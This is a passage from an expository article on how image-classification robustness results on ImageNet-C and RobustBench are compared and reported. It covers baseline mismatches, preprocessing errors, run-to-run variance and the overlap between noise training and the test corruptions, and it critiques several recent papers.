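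**The same training code.** AugMix has an mCE of 68.4 in its own paper and 65.3 in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. The plain ResNet-50s score 80.6 and 76.7. Within each paper AugMix lowers mCE by about 15%, so the two results agree well. Comparing across papers gives very different answers:

| AugMix result | Plain network at 80.6 | Plain network at 76.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 68.4 | 12.2 points better | 8.3 points better |
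| 65.3 | 15.3 points better | 11.4 points better |

AugMix leads speckle training by three points when the two share a baseline. Comparing AugMix's original score of 68.4 with speckle training's 68.3 would also make them look equal.

Both plain networks have an error of 23.9% on uncorrupted images, so this difference does not show up in clean error. Subtracting 3.9 points everywhere would not correct for it, because the gap varies by type of corruption. Compared with the other plain network, the one in the AugMix paper is about eight points worse on weather, four points worse on digital corruptions and blur, and one point better on noise.

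A paper that otherwise uses one codebase can still have this problem if it includes a downloaded model. The AugMix paper's table includes a network with smoother pooling layers, which has an mCE of 73.4. Hendrycks and colleagues used existing weights for this network but trained the others themselves. It seems seven points better than their plain network, which has an mCE of 80.6. Rusak and colleagues list the same 15 CEs for it next to a plain network at 77, which makes the gain about three points. The fair figure depends on how a plain network would have scored if trained with the code that produced the downloaded weights.

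Publishing a model's weights also helps, because other researchers can then run new tests. Patch Gaussian's weights were not available, so Rusak and colleagues could include it only by copying the accuracies from its paper.

**Test files and preprocessing.** JPEG compression can undo much of the benefit of noise training, and resizing can also affect results. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues report in *RobustBench* that, until May 2022, their code mistakenly enlarged the ImageNet-C images to 256 × 256 pixels and cropped them back to 224 × 224, although the files were already 224 pixels wide. Removing this step changed which model ranked first.

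**Repeated runs.** Most of the results in the category table come from a single trained network. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, averaged each result over five runs. Their ResNet-50s have standard errors of roughly 0.2 points on ImageNet-C. A single run varies more than an average of five, by a factor of √5, so its standard deviation would be about 0.45. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of

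√2 × 0.45 ≈ 0.6

If other training recipes vary by similar amounts, a one-point lead based on one run each is weak evidence, and speckle training leads Stylized ImageNet in mCE by about that much. Stylized ImageNet's lead of almost three points on the non-noise corruptions is much more secure.

### What the leaderboards show

Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C leaderboard lists each method's reference, mCE and clean error, and whether it is a single method or a combination. It accepts only ResNet-50s trained on ordinary ImageNet, so larger networks and extra data cannot affect the ranking. It has no category scores and does not mark overlaps with the test corruptions, so readers cannot tell from the table that ANT 3x3 ranks above AugMix because of its results on noise. Neither Gaussian nor speckle training is listed, although Gaussian training would rank directly below ANT.

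The leaderboard also mixes results from different codebases. It lists Patch Uniform at 74.3 and Stylized ImageNet at 69.3, a difference of five points. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained both for the AugMix paper, the difference was one point (74.3 against 73.3), though they used a slightly modified version of Stylized ImageNet. There is a warning about baselines next to the leaderboard, but readers have to make the correction themselves.

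RobustBench accepts any architecture, so its ImageNet ranking mixes the effects of training and network design. The top two entries are vision transformers, and the best ResNet-50 is third. Croce and colleagues have added results on ImageNet-3DCC, whose corruptions take scene geometry into account, partly to check models that "may have overfitted to ImageNet-C". They still rank entries only by average accuracy on ImageNet-C.

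To add a model to RobustBench, researchers fill in a form with fields for the architecture, any additional training data and the number of passes through the network. The form has no field for overlap between the augmentations and the test corruptions. One CIFAR-10 model has a free-text comment noting that it was trained on Gaussian noise. Other noise-trained models have no such comment, probably because the form has no dedicated field for this information.

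The entries can also be hard to identify, because RobustBench lists them by paper title. *The Many Faces of Robustness* is listed with an accuracy of 52.90%, but the paper contains several methods. Converting the published CEs gives about 52.7% for DeepAugment and 58.1% for DeepAugment with AugMix, so the entry must be DeepAugment alone.

DeepAugment's overall accuracy is between those of two versions of NoisyMix, 53.28% and 52.47%. The lower one is close to the 52.3% that Erichson and colleagues report for NoisyMix, along with 52.4% on the non-noise corruptions. DeepAugment's converted CEs give 51.8% on the non-noise corruptions, so its small lead over this version becomes a small deficit when noise is left out. Surprisingly, leaving noise out favors NoisyMix, even though it openly trains on noise. NoisyMix is about 52% accurate on the three noises, and DeepAugment about 56%. These gaps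 are too small to establish which method is better, but they show that one can't predict the effect of the noise category from a method's name.

Adding categories to RobustBench would take little work, at least for CIFAR-10, because its software already saves the result for every corruption and severity in a separate file. Croce and colleagues' instructions report that on CIFAR-10 images with the strongest fog, an ordinary network is 74.4% accurate, while three adversarially trained ones are between 22.0% and 38.8% accurate. The average leaves out this difference, and they add that adversarial training helps on average.

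### How recent papers report

Some recent papers still give a single average. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) defines robustness as average accuracy over 19 corruptions, including the four meant for tuning. Noises make up four of the 19, or 21% of the average, which is close to their share of the average over 15. But including the tuning corruptions leaves no separate ones for choosing settings, and the results can't be compared with averages over 15.

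*Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* handles this better. It averages results over all the corruptions in each benchmark, including the dissimilar C-bar sets, and uses only the 15 original corruptions to compare with RobustBench or other papers.

Wiemann and colleagues (July 2026) follow more of the protocol than most papers do. Their method trains on clean images for five epochs, adds Gaussian or impulse noise to every image for one epoch, and repeats the cycle. Both types of noise are also among the test corruptions. They report an overall average, a "structural" average that excludes the noise corruptions, and the results for each corruption.

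The structural score is informative in their CIFAR-100 results (error in percent; the noise column is calculated from the other two):

| Training | All 15 | 12 non-noise | 3 noises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 52.6 | 47.1 | 75 |
| Plain + Gaussian epochs | 47.5 | 43.2 | 65 |
| Plain + impulse epochs | 49.3 | 43.8 | 71 |
| AugMix | 36.9 | 34.6 | 46 |
| AugMix + Gaussian epochs | 35.3 | 33.9 | 41 |
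| AugMix + impulse epochs | 36.5 | 33.9 | 47 |

When added to AugMix, Gaussian noise seems to work better than impulse noise, by 1.2 points overall. With the noise corruptions excluded, the two perform equally well. Each improves on AugMix alone by 0.7 points on the remaining corruptions, a modest gain that can't come from the noise category.

The ImageNet results are harder to trust. The average that Wiemann and colleagues call mCE is a plain error rate, which the AugMix paper calls "unnormalized" corruption error. Their plain ResNet-50 has an error of 89.1%, and 82.6% even at the mildest severity. Rusak and colleagues measured about 61% for the same network, and even AlexNet's error is only 79%. Because Wiemann and colleagues' ResNet-50 performs normally on clean images (25.8% error) and on ImageNet-R (63.2%), the high error suggests a problem with the ImageNet-C images or their preprocessing.

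The effect of noise training is also strangely small. Adding impulse epochs lowers the ResNet-50's error on the three noises only from about 93% to 92%, even though impulse noise is one of them. By contrast, Rusak and colleagues' Gaussian training lowered noise error from 73% to about 42%. A fault that affects every network equally might not change the comparisons within the paper, but the mistake in RobustBench's preprocessing did change a ranking.

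One of the headline gains that Wiemann and colleagues report doesn't match their own breakdown by severity. They report that adding Gaussian epochs to sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for network weights that still work well after small changes, lowers its average error on ImageNet-C from 88.3 to 85.7%. But the errors they list for the combination at the five severities (80.2, 84.1, 87.7, 91.4 and 93.8%) average 87.4%, which would reduce the gain from 2.6 points to 0.9.

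The paper also lacks the most useful baseline, which is to mix clean and noisy images in the same batch, as Rusak and colleagues' recipe does. On CIFAR-100, Wiemann and colleagues compared their schedule with training on noise throughout, only at the start, only at the end, or at gradually decreasing strength. Their experiments therefore don't show whether alternating between clean and noisy epochs is better than adding noise to half of every batch.
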